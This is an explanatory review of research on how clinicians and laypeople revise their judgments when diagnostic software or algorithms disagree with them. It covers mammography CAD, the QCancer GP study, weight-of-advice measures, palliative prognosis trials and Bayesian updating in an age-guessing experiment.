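# When diagnostic software contradicts the clinician: how far experts defer, and what it does to accuracy

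## How a clinician's opinion and a program's advice are compared

Diagnostic software analyzes the same images, symptoms or test results as a clinician and gives an answer the clinician can compare with their own. When the two answers differ, the clinician has to either give up their opinion or overrule the program, and what happens next to the patient depends on that choice. Researchers study how far clinicians defer to the program in these cases and how often they are right to do so.

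In breast screening, for example, a radiologist looks at a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and sees nothing wrong. The radiologist then turns on a computer-aided detection (CAD) program, which marks suspicious areas on medical images, and it marks a patch of tissue in the left breast. Such a mark is called a prompt. The radiologist must now either recall the woman for further tests or keep the first opinion, the one formed before the prompt. A needless recall worries a healthy woman and may lead to a biopsy, while failing to recall a woman with cancer means she misses an early diagnosis. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe much the same steps as the typical way to use CAD.

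### Marks, diagnoses and probabilities

CAD makers intend a prompt to draw the eye to a spot, and they leave the reader (the usual name for a clinician who interprets screening images) to judge what the spot is. So the prompt in the example contradicts the opinion that the woman's left breast holds nothing worth a second look, but it does not strictly contradict the opinion that she is healthy. To count disagreements, researchers need a cruder rule. Under the natural one, reader and program disagree when the reader would send the woman home and the program has marked something, or when the reader would recall her and the program has marked nothing. A missing prompt is easy to overlook as a disagreement because nothing appears on the screen. But a reader who worries about a spot and then finds no prompt on it may take that as an all-clear, even though, as Alberdi and colleagues point out,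 the labeling of one such product expressly warned users against this.

Agreement about the whole mammogram can also hide disagreement about its parts. Suppose a woman has a tumor that is hard to see, and the program marks a harmless patch somewhere else. A reader who recalls her because of the harmless patch has made the right decision for the wrong reason. This counts as a success if the records list only "recall" or "no recall", but as a miss if they list each spot. Alberdi and colleagues went back through thousands of readers' written reports to tell such cases apart.

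Other programs name a condition. Sahiner (2020), in slides on medical-imaging software, separates aids to detection from aids to diagnosis, which may report whether disease is present, or its severity or stage. Disagreement is clearer with aids to diagnosis, as when the dermatologist writes "benign mole" and the program's label is "melanoma". Researchers still need a rule for what counts as disagreement, because two cancer stages can be one step apart or three. If a program ranks five possible diagnoses and the clinician's own is fourth, the two disagree if the researcher counts only the top diagnosis, but not if the researcher counts the whole list. With more than two possible answers, clinician and program can also differ and both be wrong, which cannot happen with a yes or no.

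When a program gives a probability, the clinician has to draw the conclusion. QCancer, a risk calculator for British general practitioners (GPs), estimates a patient's chance of cancer from demographics, risk factors and symptoms. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) used QCancer's estimates as the advice in a study of how GPs revise their own. A GP's first estimate will seldom match the program's exactly, so disagreement is a matter of degree, measured by the gap between the two, called the advice distance. A large distance may not affect the decision. If a clinic refers everyone whose risk is at least 3 in 100, estimates of 10 and 40 both lead to referral, while estimates of 2 and 4 lead to opposite decisions.

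### Two study designs

In a sequential design, the same person answers twice in one sitting, before and after seeing the advice. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on testing detection software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), includes this design for programs that readers consult only after their own reading. Psychologists call this arrangement the judge-advisor system, and *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) describes it as the typical method of research on advice.

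In the GP study, each doctor read a short description of an invented patient and estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have colorectal cancer. The doctor also gave a range around the estimate and rated how likely an urgent referral would be. The doctor then saw the same description again, with QCancer's figure and a reminder of the first answers. Doctors who wanted to keep those answers had to retype them. Pálfi and colleagues required this so that nobody would keep an answer just to save effort.

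The sequential design is useful because it records the clinician's first opinion on each case. When the final answer differs, the researcher can see a switch, a change from the first opinion to the program's answer, and can check which of the two was correct. Its weakness is that people who know advice is coming may not give the same first opinion as they would alone. Alberdi and colleagues describe a troubling scenario in which a reader finds an unclear patch and, without CAD, would recall the woman to be safe. Knowing that prompts will follow, the reader provisionally enters "no recall" and plans to decide by the prompts. No prompt appears, so the reader does not recall her. Both recorded answers are "no recall", so the researcher sees no switch, even though the program's presence changed the outcome.

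A second look at an image can change a reader's mind even without the advice. Having just written "benign" may have the opposite effect, because it gives the reader a reason to defend that answer. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), whose team included staff of the software company Koios Medical, tried more than one arrangement on breast ultrasound images in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. According to Health Imaging's *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?*, they suspected this kind of confirmation bias in the sequential readings.

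In a crossover design, the same readers judge the same cases on separate occasions, once with the program and once without. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers do not simply remember the images, but practice varies. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays marked with boxes that the researchers had drawn by hand to imitate a program's output. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same X-rays in a new order without the boxes.

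Because the advice can be on the screen from the start, this design captures effects that occur before the reader forms an opinion, such as where the reader looks and how soon the search stops. It is poor at showing what happened in a single disagreement. The reader gives no first opinion in the session with the program, so there is no switch to observe, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* about advice that people see from the start. A researcher can substitute the unaided reading from the other session, but readers do not always give the same answer to the same image twice. If a reader clears a mammogram in March but recalls the patient after viewing it with prompts in April, the prompt may have changed the decision, or the reader may have judged the image differently anyway. Over many cases these chance differences tend to even out, so the crossover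 design suits averages.

Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010), in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection*, report that the field regards the crossover design as the most valid, but conclude that investigators could save time and money with the sequential design. That advice concerns estimates of a program's overall effect. For studying how clinicians treat contradiction, the sequential design's record of first opinions is a stronger reason to choose it than the savings. Some researchers combine the two designs. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each chest film without CAD and then with one version of it, and repeated the process a month later with another version.

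### Right and wrong answers

Both designs need a measure of accuracy, and screening usually uses two. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. The invented counts below describe one reader's decisions on 2,000 women.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
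| Recall | 16 | 99 | 115 |
| No recall | 4 | 1,881 | 1,885 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Specificity is 1,881 out of 1,980, or 95%. The recall rate, the share of all women the reader calls back, is 115 out of 2,000, a little under 6%. Most of the women called back are healthy, even though the reader is right about 95% of healthy women, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. For the same reason, a single cancer changes sensitivity by five percentage points, while it takes about 20 healthy women to change specificity by one.

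Real screening yields so few cancers that researchers often build test sets with a much larger share of them. The larger share does not by itself change sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is calculated only from cases with cancer and specificity only from cases without it. But it may change how readers behave, and the FDA warns that their performance on such a set will likely differ from their performance in the clinic.

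Totals like these can hide changes in individual cases. Suppose the same reader examines the same 2,000 women's mammograms with CAD. Prompts lead the reader to recall two women whose cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the absence of prompts leads the reader to dismiss two others whose cancers the reader would have caught alone. Sensitivity is still 80%, so a crossover study that compared only the averages would find no effect, although the program had changed the outcome for four of the 20 women with cancer. In their 2013 reanalysis of mammogram readings, Povyakalo and colleagues looked for effects that such averages can hide.

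Researchers can sort the disagreements directly in a sequential study. When the clinician's first opinion and the program's advice differ on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible results: a person can keep or abandon a correct opinion when the advice is wrong, and keep or abandon a wrong opinion when the advice is correct. When the first opinion and the advice agree, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice, because they would probably have given that answer anyway. This also applies when the clinician and the program make the same error.

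This makes the choice of denominator important. Suppose a clinician and a program agree on 80 of 100 cases and differ on 20, and the clinician switches to the program's answer in ten of those 20. The final answers match the program's in 90% of all cases, and the clinician changed an answer in 10%. The first figure suggests near-total deference and the second suggests independence, but the clinician yielded in half of the disagreements. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises this problem with measures that record only whether people accept or reject a program's output, since they mix people who relied on the program with people who already held the same view.

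### The weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, a clinician can move part of the way. The weight of advice expresses the move as a share of the advice distance:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

Suppose a GP estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 10%, the program estimates 30%, and the GP then settles on 25%. The first two estimates were 20 percentage points apart and the GP moved 15 of them, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the GP kept the original estimate, and a weight of 1 means the GP fully adopted the program's.

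If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers have to leave those cases out, so the measure covers only disagreements. When the first estimate and the advice are close, small shifts change the weight a lot. If the GP starts at 10% and the advice is 11%, moving one percentage point toward the advice gives a weight of 1, and moving two gives 2. Values above 1 mean that the person overshot the advice, and negative values mean that the person moved away from it. Pálfi and colleagues follow the common practice of replacing values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0.

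An average weight can also be misleading, because a mean of 0.5 could come from doctors who all move their estimates halfway to the program's, or from a group in which half ignore the program and half copy it.

A weight of 0.5 is also the best choice when the adviser comes from the same pool as the person advised and is equally good on average, because the two estimates' errors partly cancel. A typical weight below 0.5 therefore suggests that people give their own opinion too much credit. When a program is clearly more accurate than its user, the best weight is generally above 0.5, so a clinician who always split the difference would still move too little toward the program's advice.

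### Opposite errors in the same person

Egocentric discounting means giving one's own opinion more weight than an equally good adviser's. Pálfi and colleagues list several possible causes: people stay too close to their first estimate, they may be overconfident, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a program's output when it is wrong, including when it fails to raise an alarm. Alberdi and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on pilots between errors of commission, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt, and errors of omission, such as missing a cancer because the program didn't mark it. They suggest that frequent false prompts may encourage errors of omission, because when marks are common and mostly wrong, an unmarked image seems more informative than a marked one.

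A single mistake does not establish either tendency. If a program is right in nine out of ten disagreements, a clinician who cannot tell which one it gets wrong does best to defer every time, and will then be wrong once in ten without any fault of judgment. Showing automation bias requires a comparison, for example finding that readers make more errors with the program than they, or similar readers, make on the same cases without it.

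The same clinician can show both tendencies. A radiologist may be sure that a dense patch is ordinary tissue, dismiss the program's prompt on it as another false alarm, and miss a cancer. On the next mammogram, the same radiologist may lean toward recall because of a faint distortion, decide against it because the program marked nothing, and miss another cancer. The radiologist switched to the program's view in one of two disagreements, which looks like a sensible balance between self-reliance and deference even though both final decisions were wrong.

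## How far people move toward an estimate that differs from their own

A GP who puts a patient's cancer risk at 10% might see a calculator estimate it at 12% or at 60%. The higher figure matters far more if it is right, but it is also easier to dismiss as a mistake. Psychologists have two accounts of what happens as advice gets further from a person's own estimate. In one, people shift further toward the advice up to a point and then shift less, while in the other they keep shifting further.

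### Two accounts of distant advice

The older account comes from social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland proposed in 1961 to explain persuasion. In this theory, each person has a range of acceptable opinions around their own. People move toward a message inside that range, but they argue against a message far outside it or doubt its source. If advice works the same way, people move less toward advice that is very far from their own estimate than toward advice that is moderately far from it. Researchers treat this pattern as a form of egocentric discounting, because people judge the advice by their own opinion.

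*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) extends the idea from persuasion to advice. Yaniv describes someone who guesses that two places are 10 miles apart. If an adviser says 15, the person thinks the distance is a little longer, but if the adviser says 80, the person suspects that one of them has made a large error. To test the idea, Yaniv asked students to estimate the years of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's estimate and answered again, with a small bonus for each answer that was more accurate than average.

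In Yaniv's first study, 30 students saw randomly chosen advice and gave it a mean weight of 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as the students. This was still enough to cut their average error from 56 years to 45. In the second study, a computer picked advice for 48 students from a pool of real estimates so that it lay, on average, 24, 50 or 94 years from their first answers. The half whose first answers were more accurate gave less weight to advice the further away it was (0.33, 0.27 and 0.17). The less accurate half showed no steady decline (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49). Yaniv suggests that knowledgeable people usually start near the truth, so they take a distant estimate as a sign that the adviser is wrong, whereas people who know less may suspect that they are wrong themselves. In a third study, with 76 students and artificial advice at fixed distances, the weight fell mildly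 with distance in both groups.

People can give more distant advice less weight and still move further toward it. Multiplying the knowledgeable students' weights in the second study by the average distances gives shifts of roughly 8, 14 and 16 years. These products are crude because they combine averages, but they suggest that the students moved furthest toward the most distant advice while giving it the least weight.

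Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, based their experiments on this difference. They propose a stimulus-response account, in which people respond to advice somewhat as they do to a light or a sound, and respond more when the stimulus is stronger. The strength of the stimulus is the advice distance, the gap between a person's initial estimate and the advice. People should therefore always move further as the distance grows, though each increase may add less movement than the one before.

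The weight of advice alone can't easily separate the two accounts, since it may fall with distance under both. Suppose a person's weight starts at 0.6 and drops by 0.005 for every point of distance between the advice and their own estimate. The shift is the distance times the weight, so advice 20 points away moves the person 10 points, advice 60 points away moves them 18, and advice 100 points away moves them only 10. A researcher who tested distances only up to 60 would see the shift grow steadily and miss the later decline. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to measure the shift itself over a wide range of distances.

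### Movement in small steps

Schultze and colleagues ran six experiments with a total of 344 participants, most or all of them students. Participants estimated flight distances between European capitals, the calories in foods or the dates of historical events. A computer then produced "advice" by raising or lowering each person's first answer. The change was between 5% and 75% in the first two experiments and up to 150% in later ones.

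In all six experiments, people moved further as the advice became more distant, and the movement never shrank, even at the largest distances tested. Its growth slowed clearly only in the sixth experiment, which had 98 participants. Schultze and colleagues conclude that the stimulus-response account fits better, but they cannot rule out that movement shrinks at distances they did not test. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* also reports that people shifted further toward distant advice but gave it less weight.

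The small steps showed that people gave very near advice little weight too, which Yaniv's three categories had hidden. When the advice was closest to their own answer, participants in the first experiment kept that answer about 80% of the time. In the combined data, the weight peaked when the advice was about 64% away from the first answer, and the decline after that was not statistically significant. Near advice still raised people's confidence more than distant advice did. Someone who guesses 1,000 kilometers and hears 1,050 may feel confirmed and see no reason to change the number. A weight of 0 can therefore mean that a person either rejected the advice or took it as support.

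Giving less weight to advice that is further from one's own estimate is not necessarily a bias. Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is*, show mathematically that a rational person may do this if they know their own competence better than the adviser's. For such a person, a large disagreement is evidence about the adviser as well as about the answer. If the adviser's quality is known, they should be able to infer less from the distance. Because the advice in Schultze's experiments was artificial, the experiments could not show whether people would have been more accurate if they had moved further toward it.

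### 157 doctors and a cancer calculator

Pálfi and colleagues tested the two accounts on 157 GPs, who had 14 years' experience on average. Each GP assessed 20 invented patients, ten on each of two days, giving 3,140 responses in total. The advice came from QCancer, a cancer risk calculator that its developers had validated on a large group of real patients. Its estimates for the invented patients ranged from under 1% to 57%, with a median of about 4%.

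The GPs' first estimates differed from QCancer's by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and their final estimates by 6.4. GPs moved away from the advice in only nine responses. The mean weight of advice was 0.54, one of the highest in the literature and twice the figure for the students in Yaniv's first study.

Few responses were close to that average. GPs kept their own estimate in 29.0% of responses and fully adopted the calculator's in 27.2%, and only 12% of the weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6. Pálfi and colleagues infer that the doctors used at least two strategies, sometimes choosing one of the two figures and sometimes blending them. These percentages count responses rather than doctors, so they don't show whether some GPs always copied the calculator while others never did, or whether most GPs did both. In some of the 29.0%, the doctor may have seen a calculator estimate close to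 their own and felt reassured.

A weight of 0.54 would be about right for advice from an equally good colleague, but Pálfi and colleagues think the best weight for QCancer is probably close to 1, because the calculator is based on data from millions of patients. By that standard, the GPs showed automation neglect, which means giving a program's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. They still gave the advice more weight than most people in advice experiments do.

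To see how movement depended on distance, Pálfi and colleagues fitted a curve to the responses. Without its intercept and a term for whether the GP had read about the algorithm, it is:

shift = 0.78 × distance − 0.002 × distance²

| Advice distance (points) | Shift toward the advice (points) | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 30 | 21.6 | 72% |
| 60 | 39.6 | 66% |

For a distance of 30, for example, the first term gives 23.4 and the second subtracts 1.8. The second term grows with the square of the distance, so each extra point of distance adds less to the shift than the one before. Going from 10 to 11 points adds about 0.74 of a point, while going from 60 to 61 adds about 0.54. As the distance increases, the shift grows but becomes a smaller share of the distance.

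This curve turns down only at a distance of 195 points, and two percentages cannot be more than 100 points apart. Within the possible range, a more distant estimate always moves the GP further, as the stimulus-response account predicts. This counts against the idea that doctors disregard a calculator that strongly contradicts them.

The curve shows the pattern more reliably than the exact amounts. On average the GPs moved 10.2 points of a 16.5-point distance, or 62%. That is lower than any share in the table because the table leaves out the intercept. But it is higher than the mean weight of 0.54, which counts every response equally, whereas large distances count for more in the 62%. The GPs therefore seem to have given small disagreements less weight than large ones. This matches the reluctance of Schultze's participants to adjust to very near advice, and suggests that the falling share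 in the table may not hold for the smallest distances.

### Confidence and information about the algorithm

GPs who gave narrower ranges around their first estimates moved less afterward. Each extra point of width went with about a third of a point more movement. This matches the usual finding in advice research that confident people listen less, but part of the pattern may come from the scale. A doctor who estimates a risk of 3% will probably give a narrow range, and if the calculator shows 5%, there are only two points to move. The analysis did not account for how far the advice was from the first estimate, so it can't separate the effect of confidence from that of the scale.

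GPs also changed their ranges after the advice, narrowing them in 41% of responses and widening them in 17%. Like the students, they gained more confidence when the calculator's figure was close to their own. More surprisingly, they could disagree widely with the calculator without becoming less sure. According to the fitted model, their ranges stopped narrowing only when its figure was about 56 points from their own.

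Before starting, about half of the GPs read that the algorithm's developers had derived it from the records of 2.5 million patients and that, in a separate validation study, it had distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time. Most of these GPs said they found the information understandable and trustworthy and would like such a tool in their own practice. But they moved only 0.37 of a point further than the GPs who had not been given it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

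Pálfi and colleagues also compared the evidence for and against an effect. It favored no effect, but only just met their chosen standard. One possible reason is that most of the doctors already thought well of cancer calculators, so the description had little doubt to remove. The description also covered accuracy in general and did not help the doctors recognize the patients the calculator gets wrong.

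### From estimates to referrals

A change in an estimate helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) examined whether the same GPs intended to refer the patient. After seeing the calculator's figure, they became more or less inclined to refer in 26% of cases but reversed their decision in only 3%.

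These figures are compatible with a weight of 0.54, because much of the movement need not change whether the clinician refers the patient. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines in England, sets the threshold for urgent referral at a cancer risk of 3%.

Kostopoulou and colleagues found that decisions did come closer to the guideline after the advice, with the odds of agreeing with the 3% threshold 1.45 times as high as before. If 60 of every 100 decisions had agreed before, for example, about 68 or 69 would have agreed afterward. The description of the algorithm had no discernible effect on decisions either, though it made the doctors view the algorithm more positively.

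The calculator had the most influence on GPs who had underestimated the risk. GPs were reluctant to withhold a referral when it gave a low risk, according to *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection*, which discusses the same study. So a calculator may prompt referrals that doctors would otherwise have missed but do little to prevent unnecessary ones.

Doctors may show this caution even when they trust the number. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues conclude in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* that the algorithm's estimates influence how doctors see the risk, but do not override how they weigh the harm of missing a cancer against the harm of referring too many people. A GP can accept the algorithm's estimate that a patient's risk is 2% and still decide to refer. The weight of advice would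 then be 1, although the algorithm had not changed the decision.

During the study, the GPs' risk estimates also moved closer to the calculator's, and Kostopoulou and colleagues see promise in using such tools for training. Because the calculator was the standard of comparison, this change made the doctors more accurate only if the calculator itself was accurate. If it were wrong about some kind of patient, doctors who learned from it would make the same error.

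### Palliative clinicians and security professionals

The GP study had no human adviser, so it can't show whether the doctors would have responded the same way to a person. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, made that comparison with 283 clinicians in palliative care, which looks after people with incurable illness. The clinicians read five summaries of real patients' records and estimated each patient's chance of surviving the next two weeks. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The second estimate always came from a prognostic algorithm called PiPS-B14, but only half of the clinicians were told this, while the other half believed that it came from a colleague.

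The clinicians gave the same advice a mean weight of 0.44 when they attributed it to the algorithm and 0.31 when they attributed it to a colleague. Both doctors (0.40 against 0.27) and nurses (0.46 against 0.32) weighted the algorithm more heavily. The difference was small and uncertain in the mixed group of 29 other staff.

Two details of the design make the result harder to interpret. Doctors thought they were hearing from a nurse, and everyone else thought they were hearing from a doctor. A colleague from their own profession might have carried more weight. The clinicians in the algorithm group also read that the tool had been as accurate as a doctor or nurse in an earlier study. No such reassurance appears in the summary of what the other group learned, so some of the difference may reflect that reassurance rather than a preference for algorithms. However, a similar description made almost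 no difference to the GPs.

If PiPS-B14 is about as accurate as a clinician, the best weight for its estimate is near 0.5, and the 0.44 it received was only slightly too low. The GPs gave QCancer a higher weight, 0.54, but if the best weight for that calculator was close to 1, theirs was further below it.

Laypeople also tend to prefer algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) showed 202 people a photograph and asked them to guess the weight of the person in it. Everyone then saw the same advice, which was almost exactly right. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their own guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The results were similar for predictions of song rankings and romantic attraction. When asked to guess the outcome of the romantic attraction experiment, 119 academic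 researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

The exception was a group of 70 professionals in US national security. They answered the same question about the photograph and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The professionals discounted advice from both algorithms and people. Pálfi and colleagues put the weights this group gave to advice at between 0.15 and 0.30.

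The professionals' reluctance to use advice seems to have made their forecasts less accurate. They forecast about as well as a comparison group of 301 online participants when the advice came from people, but less well when it came from an algorithm, because the online participants used that advice more. But the comparison rests on only three events, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions, which were imposed on December 29, 2016, so ignoring it would have been wise.

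Neither expertise nor seniority fully explains why the clinicians listened to advice when the security professionals did not. Yaniv's more knowledgeable students also gave advice less weight, but the security professionals resisted it even on the photograph and on car sales, where they had no special knowledge. In the palliative care trial, clinicians with at least 15 years of overall experience gave the advice about the same weight as their juniors (0.38 against 0.36), though those with more than five years in palliative care itself gave it somewhat less weight than newer staff.

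How well the tool fits the task may matter more. The GPs had a calculator built for the estimate they had to make, and many already approved of such tools. The security professionals saw a number from an unspecified "algorithm" on questions as different as a man's weight and Britain's exit from the European Union. They could reasonably have doubted that one method could handle all of these. But the online participants saw the same label and used the advice anyway, so this explanation holds only if a vague label bothers professionals more than laypeople.

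Doctors may also be less confident in their own percentage estimates. GPs routinely decide whether to refer patients, but they seldom have to state the risk as a percentage. Their first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 points on average. The security professionals made forecasts at work more often than the online participants did, which may have made them more confident in their own forecasts.

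Recruitment could also have contributed. The GPs had taken part in the researchers' earlier studies and knew this one concerned algorithms, so GPs who disliked such tools may have stayed away. No experiment has separated these explanations. To test them directly, researchers could give the same professionals a specialized tool for their own work and an unexplained algorithm for a task outside it.

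### What invented patients leave untested

The descriptions in the GP study contained almost nothing that could affect the risk beyond the factors QCancer uses. This made the comparison fair, but it also removed the best reason a doctor can have for overruling a calculator. In a real consultation, a GP may notice that a patient looks unwell or has changed since the last visit, which the calculator doesn't take into account. A weight close to 1 on the calculator's estimate may be best when the doctor has only the information the calculator uses, but too high when the doctor has more.

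The invented patients also had no eventual diagnosis, so the study shows how far the GPs moved toward QCancer but not whether the GP or QCancer was right in any one disagreement. With real patients, doctors have choices that the study did not offer, such as ordering another test before deciding.

Asking GPs to write down their own estimate first probably reduced the calculator's influence. They do not normally do this before consulting a tool, and it may have tied them to their first answer. But they knew that the researchers could compare that answer with the algorithm's, and some may have moved closer to the algorithm to avoid looking wrong. In an earlier study that Pálfi and colleagues cite, 15 GPs used QCancer in consultations with actors playing patients, and the experienced ones said that they ignored the calculator when it conflicted with their own judgment. That study did not measure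 how much they actually used it, so the findings may differ because doctors do not always do what they say, or because they respond differently in a consultation than to a written case.

Two sessions on consecutive days also provide little evidence about trust over years of use. In other experiments, people quickly lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than they were. Pálfi and colleagues do not expect this to happen with cancer calculators, because a single GP sees too few possible cancers, and learns too few of the outcomes, to judge how accurate the tool is. For the same reason, a GP would struggle to notice if the calculator worked badly for the patients in their own practice.

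## How beliefs change when the advice is a verdict or a probability of disease

QCancer gave its answer in the same units as the GPs' own estimates, so researchers could measure how far each GP moved toward it. Many programs give only a verdict, such as "malignant" or "pneumonia likely". A radiologist who puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% and then reads "pneumonia likely" has no advised number to move toward, so researchers can't calculate a weight of advice. Even when a program gives a probability, the clinician may be right to treat it as one more piece of evidence rather than as a number to move toward. If a radiologist and a program each put the chance of a rare disease at 70% for different reasons, the true chance is probably higher than 70%. Researchers use Bayes' rule to judge how far people should move in such cases.

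### Bayes' rule as a benchmark

Bayes' rule combines what someone already believed with the strength of the new evidence. Suppose a program flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 20% of those who do not, so a patient with the disease is four times as likely to be flagged as one without it. A doctor thinks a patient has a 5% chance of the disease. Among 1,000 patients like this one, 50 have the disease and the program flags 40 of them, along with 190 of the 950 who are healthy. Of the 230 flagged patients, 40 have the disease, so the flag should raise the doctor's belief from 5% to about 17%.

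In terms of odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The flag is four times as likely with the disease as without it, so its likelihood ratio is 4, and it multiplies the odds of disease by 4. A belief of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which become 4 to 19, or about 17%. A belief of 50% means even odds, which become 4 to 1, or 80%.

| Belief before the flag | Belief after the flag | Move (points) |
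|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 |
| 33% | 67% | 33 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

The same flag should therefore change an undecided doctor's belief much more than that of a doctor who is almost sure either way. A belief of exactly 0% should never change, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

This calculation gives the right answer only if the doctor's starting belief is accurate and the program's advice does not repeat evidence the doctor has already used, and in practice either condition may not hold.

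### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to a verdict given without a probability. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here how the advice is produced, which users of a program seldom know.) They showed 160 photographs of faces to each of 377 US residents recruited online. Participants gave the probability that the person was over 21 when the picture was taken, which was true of half the photographs. An on-screen assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could change their answer. Accurate answers, before or after the advice, improved their chance of a $6 bonus. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of answers, one from before the advice and one from after.

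The verdicts came from a real age-estimation program that was right 76.3% of the time. It gave the "Under 21" verdict for 70% of the people under 21 and 17.5% of those over 21, so this verdict had a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the flag above. The "Over 21" verdict was weaker evidence, with a ratio of 2.75.

When a verdict confirmed a belief that was already extreme (at least 90% or at most 10%), participants changed their estimates by less than one percentage point on average. Contradicting verdicts had a very different effect. The last column below shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to the program's actual rates.

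| First belief that the person is over 21 | Verdict | Participants' average move (points) | Move under Bayes' rule (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (average 2.5%) | Over 21 | 29 | about 4 |
| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | 8 | about 24 |
| 50% to 60% | Under 21 | 8 | about 32 |
| 90% or more (average 97.6%) | Under 21 | 20 | about 7 |

Participants changed their beliefs most where the rule calls for a small change, and only a little where it calls for a large one. This resembles the GPs' larger shifts toward estimates further from their own, although the advice here contained no number. The pattern was much the same whether the verdict was right or wrong.

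These averages include many answers that did not change. Participants kept their first belief in 78.6% of all rounds, mostly when the verdict agreed with it, and 32 of the 377 never changed an answer.

Half of the participants read that the program was right about 76% of the time, and saw its rates for each age group alongside every verdict. This made almost no difference to how they changed their beliefs, just as describing QCancer to the GPs had almost no effect. One likely reason is that the other half had already formed a similar impression. When asked afterward how often the program had been right, the informed group answered 68% on average and the uninformed group 67%. Participants who thought the program more accurate did give it more weight, and those who were more confident in their own judgment gave it less.

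### Why a large move can still be too small

The fall from 97.6% to 77.6% in the table is an overreaction only if people who report 97.6% are right about that often. These participants were much less reliable than that, with first beliefs on the correct side of 50% only 61.8% of the time. Kovach and colleagues also scored each belief by its squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Before the advice, the median participant scored 0.267, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% every time.

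If people who say 98% are right only three times out of four, their starting odds should be 3 to 1. An "Under 21" verdict cuts those odds to 3 to 4, so their belief should fall to 43%, whereas the participants stopped at about 78%. That was lower than their stated 98% warranted, but higher than their record would have warranted. A belief of 43% would also have changed their answer from "over 21" to "under 21".

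The accuracy figures also suggest that participants should have relied more on the program overall. After the advice, their beliefs were on the correct side 66.2% of the time, which was more than four points better than before but ten points below the program's accuracy. Copying the program would have made 91% of participants more accurate than they were with their final beliefs.

### Three models of the moves

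Kovach and colleagues tested three formulas against these data. One of them, the quasi-Bayesian model, is Bayes' rule with adjustable weights on the advice and on the person's own first belief. It also allows for a lean toward one of the two answers. A weight of 1 means full strength. The best-fitting weights were 0.51 for the advice and 0.78 for the first belief.

Under the contraction rule, each verdict stands for one typical belief, and people move a fixed share of the way toward it. For "Over 21", the estimates are 85% for that belief and 30% for the share, so someone who starts at 2.5% should end at about 27%. Oddly, someone who already agrees strongly, at 95%, should drop to 92% after seeing "Over 21", because 95% is above the typical belief.

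Weighted inertial updating treats a verdict as a range of probabilities. "More likely Over 21" fits any belief from 50% to 100%, so people already in that range stay where they are. People outside it move an estimated 56% of the way to the nearest edge. Someone at 2.5% should go to about 29%, and someone at 45% only to about 48%. In a looser version, people can place the edge somewhere other than 50%. For "Over 21", the estimated edge was 68%, as if participants took "more likely" to mean odds of about two to one.

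In the experiment, people who started at an average of 2.5% ended at 31.8% after an "Over 21" verdict. The quasi-Bayesian model with its best-fitting weights predicts only about 10%. It can't produce such a large change because multiplying very small odds still leaves a small probability, and the predicted change shrinks to zero as a belief approaches certainty. The model also doesn't allow for a range of beliefs that people leave unchanged, although participants left most of theirs unchanged. It accounted for 42% of the predictable variation in the answers, compared with about 91% for each of the other two models. Kovach and colleagues checked whether the model fit poorly only because people round their answers to 0% or 100%, but treating those answers as less extreme did not change the ranking.

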